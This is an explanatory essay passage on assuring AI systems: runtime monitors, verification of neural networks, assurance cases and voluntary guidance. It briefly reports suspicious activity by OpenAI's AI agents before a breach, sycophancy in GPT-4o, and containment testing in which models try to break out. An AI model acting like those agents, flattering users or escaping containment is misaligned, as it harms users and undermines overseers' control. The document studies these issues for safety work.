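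Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built this arrangement for a pendulum that a motorised arm has to keep balanced upright. Let x be a list of four numbers that describe the angles and speeds of the arm and the pendulum, all zero when the pendulum is balanced at its target position. From the equations of motion, the researchers calculated a matrix P such that the simple controller should be able to restore balance from any state with xᵀPx < 1. The switching rule is:

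- The neural network stays in control while xᵀPx < 1.
- The simple controller takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1.
- The network gets control back when xᵀPx falls below 0.1.

The gap between 0.1 and 1 stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly. In one experiment, a hard push sent the pendulum towards a fall while the network was in control. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored the balance, and the network then took over again.

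This arrangement is well suited to unanticipated failures because the rule depends only on the state of the pendulum, not on whether a push, a network fault or an attack caused the problem. However, the rule is only as reliable as the estimate of the safe region. When the researchers varied the numbers in their model by 5%, the simple controller recovered from every state they sampled in the region, but they acknowledge that this is not proof. Their monitor also checked the current state instead of predicting the next one, so one extreme command could in principle push the pendulum too far before the simple controller took over, though this never happened in their experiments.

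They also tested a small rover whose monitor lowers the speed limit as obstacles get closer and then triggers a stop. A person has to confirm before the network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. At its top speed of 3 metres a second, the rover would travel 30 centimetres in that time, before it began to brake. The monitor's zones at the sides were smaller than those in front, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

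Nobody can write a test like xᵀPx < 1 for medical advice. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adapts the idea to AI agents that change cloud-computing systems, using a gate that must approve each change before it takes effect. The gate can reliably block every unapproved change, but the judgement that a change is safe remains probabilistic, so false alarms are again a problem.

### Little evidence from real use

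Few publications on monitoring report tests in real use. Of the 136 that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 52.9% reported tests only in laboratory or academic settings and 23.5% included no evaluation. Only 13.2% involved an industrial evaluation or a study of practitioners, and these dealt mainly with performance, drift and data quality. The rest were conceptual papers, experience reports and opinion. The experiments by Feng, Skurka and Nesti and their colleagues also took place outside commercial use.

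The review covers only published work, so it can't show how many companies monitor their systems. It also excluded language models. Developers therefore have little published evidence for predicting how many real and false alarms a monitor will produce in their own product.

### Fallback plans, rollback and the authority to stop

For a triage assistant, the fallback might be a fixed page with emergency numbers or a call to a nurse. The fallback needs enough capacity to handle false alarms as well as real problems. If nurses are the fallback and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of a million conversations a day, they will receive 10,000 unnecessary calls daily.

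Rollback means restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. It works best when an update caused the fault, and it doesn't help if the world has changed and the old version is just as wrong. The operator may then have to switch the system off, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. Only one publication in Naveed and colleagues' review measures how often developers roll models back or how long recovery takes, but the review left out work on adapting systems to fix problems found in use.

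Monitoring achieves little unless someone acts on its alerts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its AI agents on 27 June 2026, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The monitor had worked, and the staff seem to have been able to stop the evaluation. A rule agreed in advance might have helped, such as pausing any run with a serious alert until somebody has explained the alert. Such a rule is practical if it pauses only the affected run, because a developer with a thousand false alarms a day could pause a thousand runs but could not shut down the whole product each time. Staff also need permission to stop something larger when several alerts point to the same cause,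 even if that delays a launch.

An incident report records what the system did and how people noticed and responded. The developer can turn the incident into a new test, and other companies can check whether their own systems fail the same way. Some laws require reports of serious incidents, but near misses are worth recording too, because they can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone.

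### Harm that monitoring comes too late for or cannot see

Monitoring covers inputs that no tester would have invented, so it is good at finding unknown triggers for known failures. It also catches some failures that nobody listed, because an out-of-distribution monitor flags them as unusual or users complain. Tracking aggregate figures, such as the share of users whom a triage assistant sends to a doctor, can reveal harm that builds up over many acceptable answers.

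A monitor can prevent harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm.

The rover met this condition because a program made the decision. For fast systems, even the calculation can take too long. In one test, Skurka and colleagues' prototype took 20 milliseconds per risk estimate, though they had not optimised it for speed. Nesti and colleagues checked their pendulum every 2 milliseconds. A weekly drift report could show that a triage assistant had begun to underrate asthma attacks, but too late for patients who had already followed its advice.

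Some harm is also irreversible. Nobody can take back private data that an agent has published, or recover the only copy of a file it has deleted. The check has to run before such actions take effect, even though this slows down harmless actions too.

Other harm doesn't show up in the data the monitor observes, such as when a user follows bad advice and gets sicker at home. The developer could contact a random sample of users a week later and ask what happened. But the people who became seriously ill are among the least likely to reply, so the developer would also need hospital records.

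## What can be proved about a learned system, and what has to be argued instead?

Testing and monitoring examine one input at a time, so neither can rule out a failure on an input not yet seen. A mathematical proof can, because it covers every input in a stated range. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, though mostly for small networks and narrow ranges. When developers cannot prove a property, they have to argue for it by combining several incomplete pieces of evidence.

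### Proving that a decision stays the same

The property researchers most often try to prove is *local robustness*, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define for a network f and an input x. In slightly simplified form, f is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

An input is a list of numbers, and the condition lets each number change by up to ε. For a photograph, ε is often 1/255, one step of brightness. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If each can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, the picture has 3^3,072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits. Testing them all is impossible.

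Checking this property doesn't require knowing the right answer. The property resembles the paraphrase rule in metamorphic testing, except that a proof covers every permitted change. It also has the same weakness, because a robust network can still consistently misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

The simplest way to prove robustness is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a network computes y = 2a − b and decides "yes" if y is positive. The input is a = 1 and b = 0.5, and ε is 0.1, so a lies in [0.9, 1.1] and b in [0.4, 0.6]. The smallest possible y combines the smallest a with the largest b, and the largest possible y does the opposite:

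- lowest y = 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2
- highest y = 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8.

Since y is positive throughout [1.2, 1.8], the decision is "yes" for every permitted input. A program can repeat this calculation for each neuron, layer by layer. Many neurons also replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU and written max(0, z). The program applies ReLU to both ends of the range.

These *interval bounds* are always valid but can be too loose. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and subtracts the highest value from the lowest and the lowest from the highest, which gives [−1, 1]. This looseness builds up over many layers. If the final range includes both positive and negative values, the network may still be robust, but the calculation hasn't proved it.

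### Tighter bounds and exact solvers

One example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Its output is y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. Each neuron can reach 1, so interval bounds put y between −0.5 and 1.5, which doesn't prove that y is positive. The lower bound is loose because no single input makes both neurons reach 1.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0, and if x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0. In both cases y is at least 0.5, so y is always positive. But n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

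Another remedy is to track how each neuron depends on the input. When z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, max(0, z) is never above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). Here that gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the program adds these bounds, x cancels out and the sum is at most 1, which proves that y is at least 0.5 without any splitting.

*Branch and bound* combines the two remedies. The program first computes bounds for the whole problem. If these don't settle it, the program splits the problem on one neuron or on part of the input range and computes tighter bounds for each part. It repeats this on the unproved parts until none remain, it finds a counterexample or it runs out of time. With unlimited time, an exact solver of this kind always reaches an answer.

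Reluplex, published in 2017, made exact proofs possible for networks with a practical use. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks took up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and took five inputs describing the position, heading and speed of another aircraft relative to the unmanned one. Each network scored five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still fail on inputs between those tested.

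Reluplex searches for a violation of the property. It writes the network and the violation as equations and inequalities, lets some neurons temporarily break the max(0, z) rule, and then repairs them. It splits a neuron into two cases only if that neuron has needed five repairs. If no set of values satisfies all the conditions, no violation exists.

Reluplex proved two properties for 42 networks in about 11 hours in total. Under both, the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. Reluplex also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

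Another counterexample revealed a problem with the specification. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

Developers of verification tools now compare them in an annual competition. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the seventh competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight teams a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks. PyRAT, which came third, proved each of the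 first 45 ACAS Xu problems in less than three seconds.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest had 138 million. The table gives the winner's results on six of the 24 problem sets.

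| Task of the network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
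| Classifying images with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is. The winner had no trouble with the largest network, although some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, were about 2,000 times smaller, but 77 of their problems went unsolved.

The overall figure of 94% is weak evidence of a developer's chances with their own network. The sentence problems make up almost a third of the total, and without them the winner's share is 91%. The people who proposed the problems also chose them to suit the competition, for example by removing those that were too easy.

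Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but training them to be robust to larger changes makes them less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained for ε = 2/255, was right on 83.5% of test pictures, and a verifier could prove it both right and robust on 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools submitted at least one incorrect or invalid result, including the winner, which had one. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may be far better at these problems or wrong about some of them, and the scoring doesn't show which. In the long term,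 the organisers want tools to produce proofs that others can check.

Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding meant they could not fully guarantee Reluplex's own results.

The sentence problems show why proofs about language are hard to interpret. A language model turned each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box around them. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gave the right decision everywhere in the box. Some of the sentences were medical questions, so a triage assistant could use such a classifier as a filter. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. The proof also covers only the classifier, not the much larger model that would write the answers.

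### Statistical certificates

In *randomised smoothing*, the developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and uses the most common decision. The certificate applies to that decision, and producing it doesn't require analysing the inside of the network.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the majority decision for a share p of all possible noisy copies. If somebody moves the original input by a distance r, most of the noisy copies still fall in the same region, so p can't drop far. In the worst case it drops to

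Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The decision stays the same while this share is above one half, which means that

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The developer can estimate p with the 3/n rule. If 1,000 noisy copies all produce the same decision, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the certificate covers a distance of 0.25 × 2.75, or 0.69. In a picture made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, that distance allows every number to change by about 3/255 at once. Running 100,000 copies without a disagreement would extend the distance only to 1.00.

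This method works for networks of any size, as long as the developer has enough computing power for the runs. Its certificates have a small chance of being wrong, and strong noise makes the network less accurate. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer probabilistic guarantees using conformal prediction instead. NNV's developers say conformal prediction works better on large networks than their exact methods.

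### Could a proof cover a general-purpose system?

Supporters of *guaranteed safe AI* want to prove that a system's actions will have acceptable consequences. Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how actions affect the surroundings, a *specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. The verifier may also prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Supporters argue that testing can't provide enough evidence about rare and catastrophic failures. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative.

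The drone problems in the competition are a small-scale example. One network controls the drone, and another, trained to approximate the drone's physics, serves as the world model. The specification requires, roughly, that the drone return to a stable state from anywhere in a given region. The winner settled all 80 problems, 68 of them by proof.

Such a proof applies to a real drone only if the approximate physics is accurate enough. If the model leaves out gusts of wind, a gust can crash the drone without contradicting the proof. A world model for a triage assistant would have to predict how patients describe their symptoms, how illnesses develop and which advice people follow. A model can give cautious ranges instead of exact predictions, which helps when the strength of the wind is uncertain, but not when the modellers forgot about wind. Very wide ranges also bring back the problem of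 x − x, where the bounds are valid but too loose to prove anything useful.

Writing the specification is difficult too. Even for ACAS Xu, with five inputs and five outputs, one of the initial properties ruled out acceptable behaviour. "Harmful medical advice" is much harder to define. A developer can instead prove something narrower, such as that an assistant never sends patient records outside the hospital. If ordinary software controls the connection, engineers may be able to prove this without analysing the model.

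The verifier faces a problem of scale. Llama 3.3 70B, the older language model used in *AuditBench*, has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition. Supporters can answer that nobody has to verify the whole model, because it could write a plan or a program together with a proof that a small trusted program could check. Verification tools are also becoming easier to build. The runner-up in the competition, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error, and its developers created it in two months with Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. But even with better verifiers, the world model and specification would still be missing, and those seem to me the harder obstacles for systems that deal with people.

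Even the best verifier can prove only what somebody has specified. This works very well for known kinds of failure, because the proof covers every trigger in the stated range, including those no tester would have thought of, but it doesn't protect against other kinds. For example, the inputs to the ACAS Xu networks describe only one other aircraft, so no proof about these networks alone can show that avoiding it won't mean turning towards a second one.

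### Building an assurance case

An assurance case, or safety case, makes the remaining reasoning explicit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Bloomfield and Rushby add that making a system more reliable counts as assurance only if the developer can also justify a limit on how often it fails.

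A case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A good one also records the reasons to doubt each step. Suppose the developer of a triage assistant claims that no more than one emergency in 10,000 ends without correct advice to get help at once. The assistant's page displays the ambulance number when needed, and a monitor passes suspicious conversations to a nurse.

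| Part of the claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses at most 1 emergency in 1,000 | 3,000 independent test emergencies without a miss | Real patients may describe their symptoms differently |
| Whenever the assistant recommends emergency care, the page displays the ambulance number | A formal proof about the page's code | The browser may not display what the code sends |
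| The monitor and nurses correct at least 90% of misses in time | They corrected 190 of 200 misses planted in a trial | Planted misses may be easier to spot than real ones |

The argument multiplies the assistant's failure rate by the share of misses that nobody corrects, which gives 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Each of the two statistical limits holds with at least 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90%. But if the monitor learned from data similar to the assistant's, it may overlook the same emergencies. In the worst case it catches none of the real misses, and the limit goes back to one in 1,000. Writing the case down therefore shows the developer that it would be worth making the planted misses more realistic.

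Suppose a phone maker starts shortening notifications. The assistant often begins with a calming sentence, so the locked screen shows only "Try not to worry, many people have this symptom." The advice to call an ambulance comes next, and some users miss it because they never open the message. This happens even though all the evidence is sound. The test results still stand because the graders read whole answers. The proof is still correct because the page displays the number to anyone who opens it. The monitor raises no alert because the conversation contains the right advice.

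Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many such failures to analysts drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. They cite researchers who applied STPA to a system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. An STPA diagram that included the patient's phone might have revealed the problem with notifications. The developer would also have to review the case whenever something around the assistant changes, even if the assistant stays the same.

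### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Critics object that the people who write an assurance case usually know what it has to conclude. These writers often work for the developer, and the launch date may be fixed. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and they may describe a serious doubt as a minor one. A long, well-organised document can then make a weak argument look convincing.

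Defenders reply that a developer without an assurance case also has reasons for launching, but nobody else can examine them. A written case at least lets a reviewer ask why 200 planted misses are enough or who chose them. To counter the bias, defenders suggest that authors list what would prove the claim false and search for it, and that an independent reviewer try to defeat the argument. A developer could also measure how good its reviewers are by planting flaws in some assurance cases, much as researchers plant faults in models to test auditors.

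These replies are persuasive only if a reviewer's objection can stop a launch. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI's testers said that something felt off, and the company launched it anyway. A safety case would have recorded their doubts, but the same managers could still have given more weight to the A/B test.

### Making the case before training

Developers have usually discussed safety cases in connection with releasing a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In such a run, they train one of the most capable models by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and does not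 demand it before every run. It acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The post is the company's own account, and these reviewers lack the independence from OpenAI that critics of safety cases would want.

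A case written before or during training covers a model that will keep changing, so test results can quickly go out of date. Much of the evidence therefore has to be about containment. OpenAI says that it cuts its research systems off from the internet, monitors its models, and has its strongest models try to break out. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend relying as little as possible on the AI component and as much as possible on simpler systems around it, which engineers can test more thoroughly and sometimes prove properties of. But evidence that a model can't escape during training doesn't show whether it will give good advice after release, so the developer needs a separate argument for that.

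## What does voluntary guidance ask for, and why do critics expect little from it?

Developers have plenty of official advice to test their systems, monitor them and plan for failure. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reports that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Most of these principles are too general to help a test engineer, but a few organisations have published guidance that deals directly with testing and failure.

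### What the main documents ask for

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. Its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises their final guidelines, which set out seven requirements. One is that systems be technically robust, which includes being safe, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. Much of this wording can be read in different ways. For example, "reproducible" could mean that a system gives the same text every time, which the model in Horace He's experiment did not do even at temperature zero, or only that a triage assistant gives the same patient the same level of urgency.

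The guidelines came with a list of questions for developers. Organisations tested the list for five months in 2019, and in July 2020 the experts published a revised version called ALTAI, a checklist that developers fill in themselves. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had stressed that the guidelines were not legally binding and that no such list could ever be complete.

The engineers' association IEEE puts more weight on checks by outsiders. Its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) recommends that developers design, specify and document their systems so that regulators and accident investigators can apply "strong verification and validation techniques". The recommendation does not specify which techniques count as strong. IEEE also proposes an independent international body that would certify products and check them again after release.

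NIST, the American government's standards institute, goes into more detail. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its AI Risk Management Framework, asks organisations to

- test systems before release and regularly during use
- show that a system works under conditions similar to those in which people will use it
- document the test sets, the metrics and the limits of the results
- monitor the system in use
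- show that it can "fail safely", particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge.

NIST also wants people other than the front-line developers to take part in regular assessments. All of this is voluntary, and organisations may pick the parts that suit them. NIST is revising version 1.0, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

The framework does less about unanticipated failures than about known ones. An organisation lists its risks and then evaluates the system for those risks. NIST also asks it to document the risks it cannot measure, and to collect feedback from people outside the development team about unanticipated impacts. An organisation that follows this advice will hear about a new kind of failure if one of those people notices it. To find one before release, it would still have to choose its own method, such as STPA or red-teaming.

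ISO and IEC have published two documents on testing AI. Their 2020 guidelines describe approaches but impose no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (November 2025), a technical specification, does set requirements, but only for organisations that choose to follow it. Testers must follow the processes in an existing international standard for software testing and document their work as another standard prescribes. They identify risks, rate each by likelihood and severity, and choose tests to match. The specification adds two stages to ordinary software testing, one for the data and one for the model, and calls for the model tests to be repeated periodically once the system is in use. It costs 159 Swiss francs on the ISO/IEC sales page, and the standards it relies on are separate documents.

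A developer following voluntary guidance needs to know what method to use, what counts as a pass, who is in charge and how to prove that it did the work. The documents differ in how much of this they specify.

| Document | Method | Threshold | Responsible person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | General requirements and a checklist | None | Asks for mechanisms that ensure responsibility | Completed self-assessment |
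| IEEE, 2019 | "Strong" verification and validation | None | Proposes an independent body to oversee products | Certificate from that body |
| NIST, 2023 | Desired outcomes, with methods left to the organisation | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Executives, with documented roles below them | Records of tests, metrics and results |
| ISO/IEC guidelines, 2020 | Describe ways to test complex, poorly specified systems | None | None required | None required |
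| ISO/IEC specification, 2025 | Risk-based testing with named types of test | Acceptable performance in the intended use | Stakeholders, whom the organisation identifies | Test documents in a standard form |

The newer technical documents are much more specific than the ethics guidelines about methods and records, but hardly more specific about thresholds. The EU experts gave a good reason for this in their draft. A system that recommends songs raises different concerns from one that recommends critical medical treatment, so no single failure rate would suit both. But this leaves the choice of threshold to the developer, who also pays for the tests. By the 3/n rule, a developer who tolerates one missed emergency in 10,000 needs ten times as many test cases as one who tolerates one in 1,000, yet both can say that they tested the system against their own risk tolerance.

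### Turning "a fallback plan" into an engineering task

The EU requirement for a fallback plan is a few words long. Before engineers can build one for a triage assistant, somebody has to decide what "something goes wrong" means. It might mean that the server is down, that the model's answers have become erratic, or that a user with chest pain has received bad advice. Software can easily detect a server failure, but detecting bad advice requires a monitor that can assess medical conversations.

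The developer next has to decide how sensitive the monitor should be, which depends on what takes over when it raises an alarm. A fixed page with emergency numbers can handle any number of false alarms, but nurses can handle only a limited number. The developer can hire more nurses, accept more missed emergencies or reserve the nurses for the highest scores.

The developer must also decide how quickly the fallback has to start, who may switch the assistant off, and who decides when to switch it back on. NIST's voluntary Playbook, a companion to its framework, helps with some of this. The copy on myctrl.tools recommends backup systems and thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a component, though the developer still has to set those thresholds. It also lists reasons for taking a system out of operation, including an impending risk that nobody can mitigate in time.

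Finally, the fallback itself needs testing. According to myctrl.tools, the Playbook suggests stress-testing a system beyond its known limits and using "chaos engineering", in which engineers put a system under extreme conditions to see how it responds. Developers should then document the conditions under which the system failed safely.

After all these decisions, the plan might read:

- When the monitor's risk score exceeds 0.8, the page displays the ambulance number within two seconds and sends the conversation to a nurse.
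- If no nurse opens it within three minutes, the assistant stops answering and tells the user to phone for help.
- The head of clinical safety can switch the assistant off without anybody's approval.
- Every month, engineers run 600 planted emergencies, and the number must appear in all of them.

Engineers can build and test this. If the planted cases resemble real ones and a monthly run has no failures, we can be 95% confident that the number is missing in fewer than one emergency in 200. None of these figures comes from the EU experts, and a clinician could reasonably dispute each one.

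Another developer might write "users can contact support by email" and consider the requirement met. On a self-assessment, both developers can say they have a fallback plan. The detailed plan also has a gap, because its first two rules depend on a monitor that looks only for missed emergencies. If the assistant began giving dangerous advice about mixing medicines, only the person with authority to switch it off could respond, and only after hearing about the problem.

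### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, describes such guidelines as often "procedurally weak", meaning they state aspirations without making clear how to implement them. Mittelstadt suggests why this matters more in AI than elsewhere. The principles in AI guidelines closely resemble those of medical ethics, which he argues have had considerable influence on doctors because medicine has common aims, professional norms, proven ways to put principles into practice, and accountability. AI development lacks all four, so we should not expect the same principles to work as well there.

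The argument starts with a difference in aims between medicine and AI development. Doctors and patients both want the patient to recover, and doctors have a *fiduciary duty*, an obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. When a safety measure costs money, the company's interests can conflict with the user's, and no professional rule gives the user priority.

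One can object that hospitals also have budgets and that private companies develop many new treatments. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation prevents these pressures from overriding patients' health. If so, patients are protected at least partly by law rather than by a shared goal, which seems to weaken the premise about aims. But the reply strengthens his wider case, because AI had no comparable body of law when he wrote.

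His premise about norms is that medicine has, over its history, developed detailed accounts of what good practice requires. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Later codes responded to disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The codes of IEEE and the ACM, an association of computing professionals, are short and theoretical compared with the guidance doctors now have.

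Unpredictability makes it harder to develop such norms. Mittelstadt points out that developers often can't predict what their design choices will lead to and may never see the effects on users. Large teams build the systems, so a failure is hard to trace to one person's decision. An engineer who changes the training data may never learn that asthma patients now get worse advice, while a doctor who gives the wrong dose usually finds out.

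Defenders of guidance can answer that medicine needed more than a century to get this far, and that AI developers also learn from failures. OpenAI, for example, promised to add sycophancy tests after its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But one company's lesson becomes a professional norm only if other companies adopt it and treat those who ignore it as negligent.

The premise about methods is that agreeing on principles does not put them into practice. In medicine, ethics committees, professional boards and a large stock of earlier cases help with this. An AI developer who wants a system to be "fair" has to choose between definitions that reasonable people dispute, then turn the chosen one into a requirement and the requirement into code. Mittelstadt argues that each of these steps needs its own justification. Even universal agreement that AI should be fair would not support a particular developer's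 definition. Researchers have proposed methods for building values into technology, but have mostly studied them in universities, where commercial pressure is lower.

This premise is less convincing for testing than for fairness. People who disagree about justice can still agree that a triage assistant should not send a heart attack patient to bed, and the ISO/IEC specification describes how to turn that risk into a set of tests. Some disputes about values remain, though. Reducing the number of missed emergencies usually means sending more healthy people to hospital, and no test can determine how many unnecessary visits are worth one avoided death.

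The last premise is about accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, so expulsion from the ACM or IEEE does not prevent them from working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. He also cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students.

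He concludes that a company loses nothing by signing up to a vague code and can improve its reputation. Such declarations can even do harm, because they give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

### Does a lack of penalties make guidance useless?

Other critics focus on enforcement. Thilo Hagendorff argues in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) that AI ethics has no means of enforcing its demands. Luke Munn goes further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), calling ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated and toothless. By "isolated" he means that they exist in an industry and an education system that largely ignore ethics.

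These criticisms do not apply equally to the documents above. "Meaningless" may fairly describe a promise to respect human dignity, but it does not fit a requirement to document tests in a standard form. Both are "toothless" in the sense that neither carries legal penalties.

Mittelstadt also claims less than Munn. Mittelstadt's title says that principles alone cannot *guarantee* ethical AI, which is easy to accept. Suppose 30 of 100 developers test their fallback plans, and another ten start doing so because of a new guideline. Sixty still don't, so the guideline has guaranteed nothing, but it has helped the customers of those ten. To show that guidance is useless, a critic would need evidence that developers behave the same with it as without it. The absence of penalties makes that more likely but does not prove it.

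The meta-analysis partly supports both sides. It counts against guidelines that a company publishes but doesn't enforce. But the enforcement that made codes effective came from within organisations, so a company can enforce its own code without a law. It could, for instance, let its testers stop a launch when a fallback plan fails its monthly test. A hospital that buys triage software could also make the ISO/IEC specification a condition of the contract, which would give the supplier a financial reason to follow it.

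A weakness of internal enforcement, however, is that the managers who give testers the power to stop a launch can take it away when a competitor is about to release something better. Customers can enforce a standard only if they know enough to ask for it, and individual users of a free chatbot rarely negotiate a contract that could require it. Mittelstadt thinks companies' fear for their reputations helps only while the public is paying attention.

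He would keep ethics guidelines, but he also recommends binding accountability structures, independent audits and more case studies of commercial systems. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. Licensing would create a penalty that affects an engineer's livelihood, but it would be hard to apply to a product that hundreds of people from different professions and countries have built.

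### Guidance as preparation for standards and laws

Guidance can also matter as a step towards regulation. Larsson notes that democratic legislation is slow while AI develops quickly, which leaves a gap that guidelines can fill. They also give lawmakers a vocabulary and a list of problems. Even Mittelstadt writes that if AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users, the approach based on principles could count as a success.

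Something like this happened in Europe. The expert group published its guidelines in April 2019, and in February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper with options for regulation. The Commission describes the White Paper as "largely inspired" by the group's work. A public consultation then drew more than 1,200 contributions, and the EU later adopted its AI Act.

The sequence shows that voluntary guidance doesn't always keep governments from regulating, but it is weaker evidence that the guidelines brought the law about. Larsson reports that Ursula von der Leyen, while still a candidate for President of the Commission, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. There was therefore political pressure for a law apart from the guidelines, which may have influenced the law's content more than its existence. One case also doesn't show that guidance never delays regulation.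 The experts wrote in their draft that they did not intend to deter regulation, but companies could still use the guidelines as an argument against it.

In the United States, NIST is using guidance to prepare standards. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes a pilot project in which NIST drafts a text, collects comments and plans to pass the result to a standards organisation. The first draft contains templates for the information that developers publish about their systems. A standard based on it would still be voluntary, but it would give lawmakers an agreed format to refer to.

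Preparation of this kind is most useful when it settles how to measure something. Standards normally depend on two independent laboratories getting the same result from the same test, which is difficult when a language model can give a different answer each time to the same question. One solution is to standardise the procedure and compare failure rates instead of individual answers. Two laboratories might each put the same 500 questions to a triage assistant ten times, and the standard could state how far apart their failure rates may be. A law could then set a maximum failure rate without explaining how to measure it.

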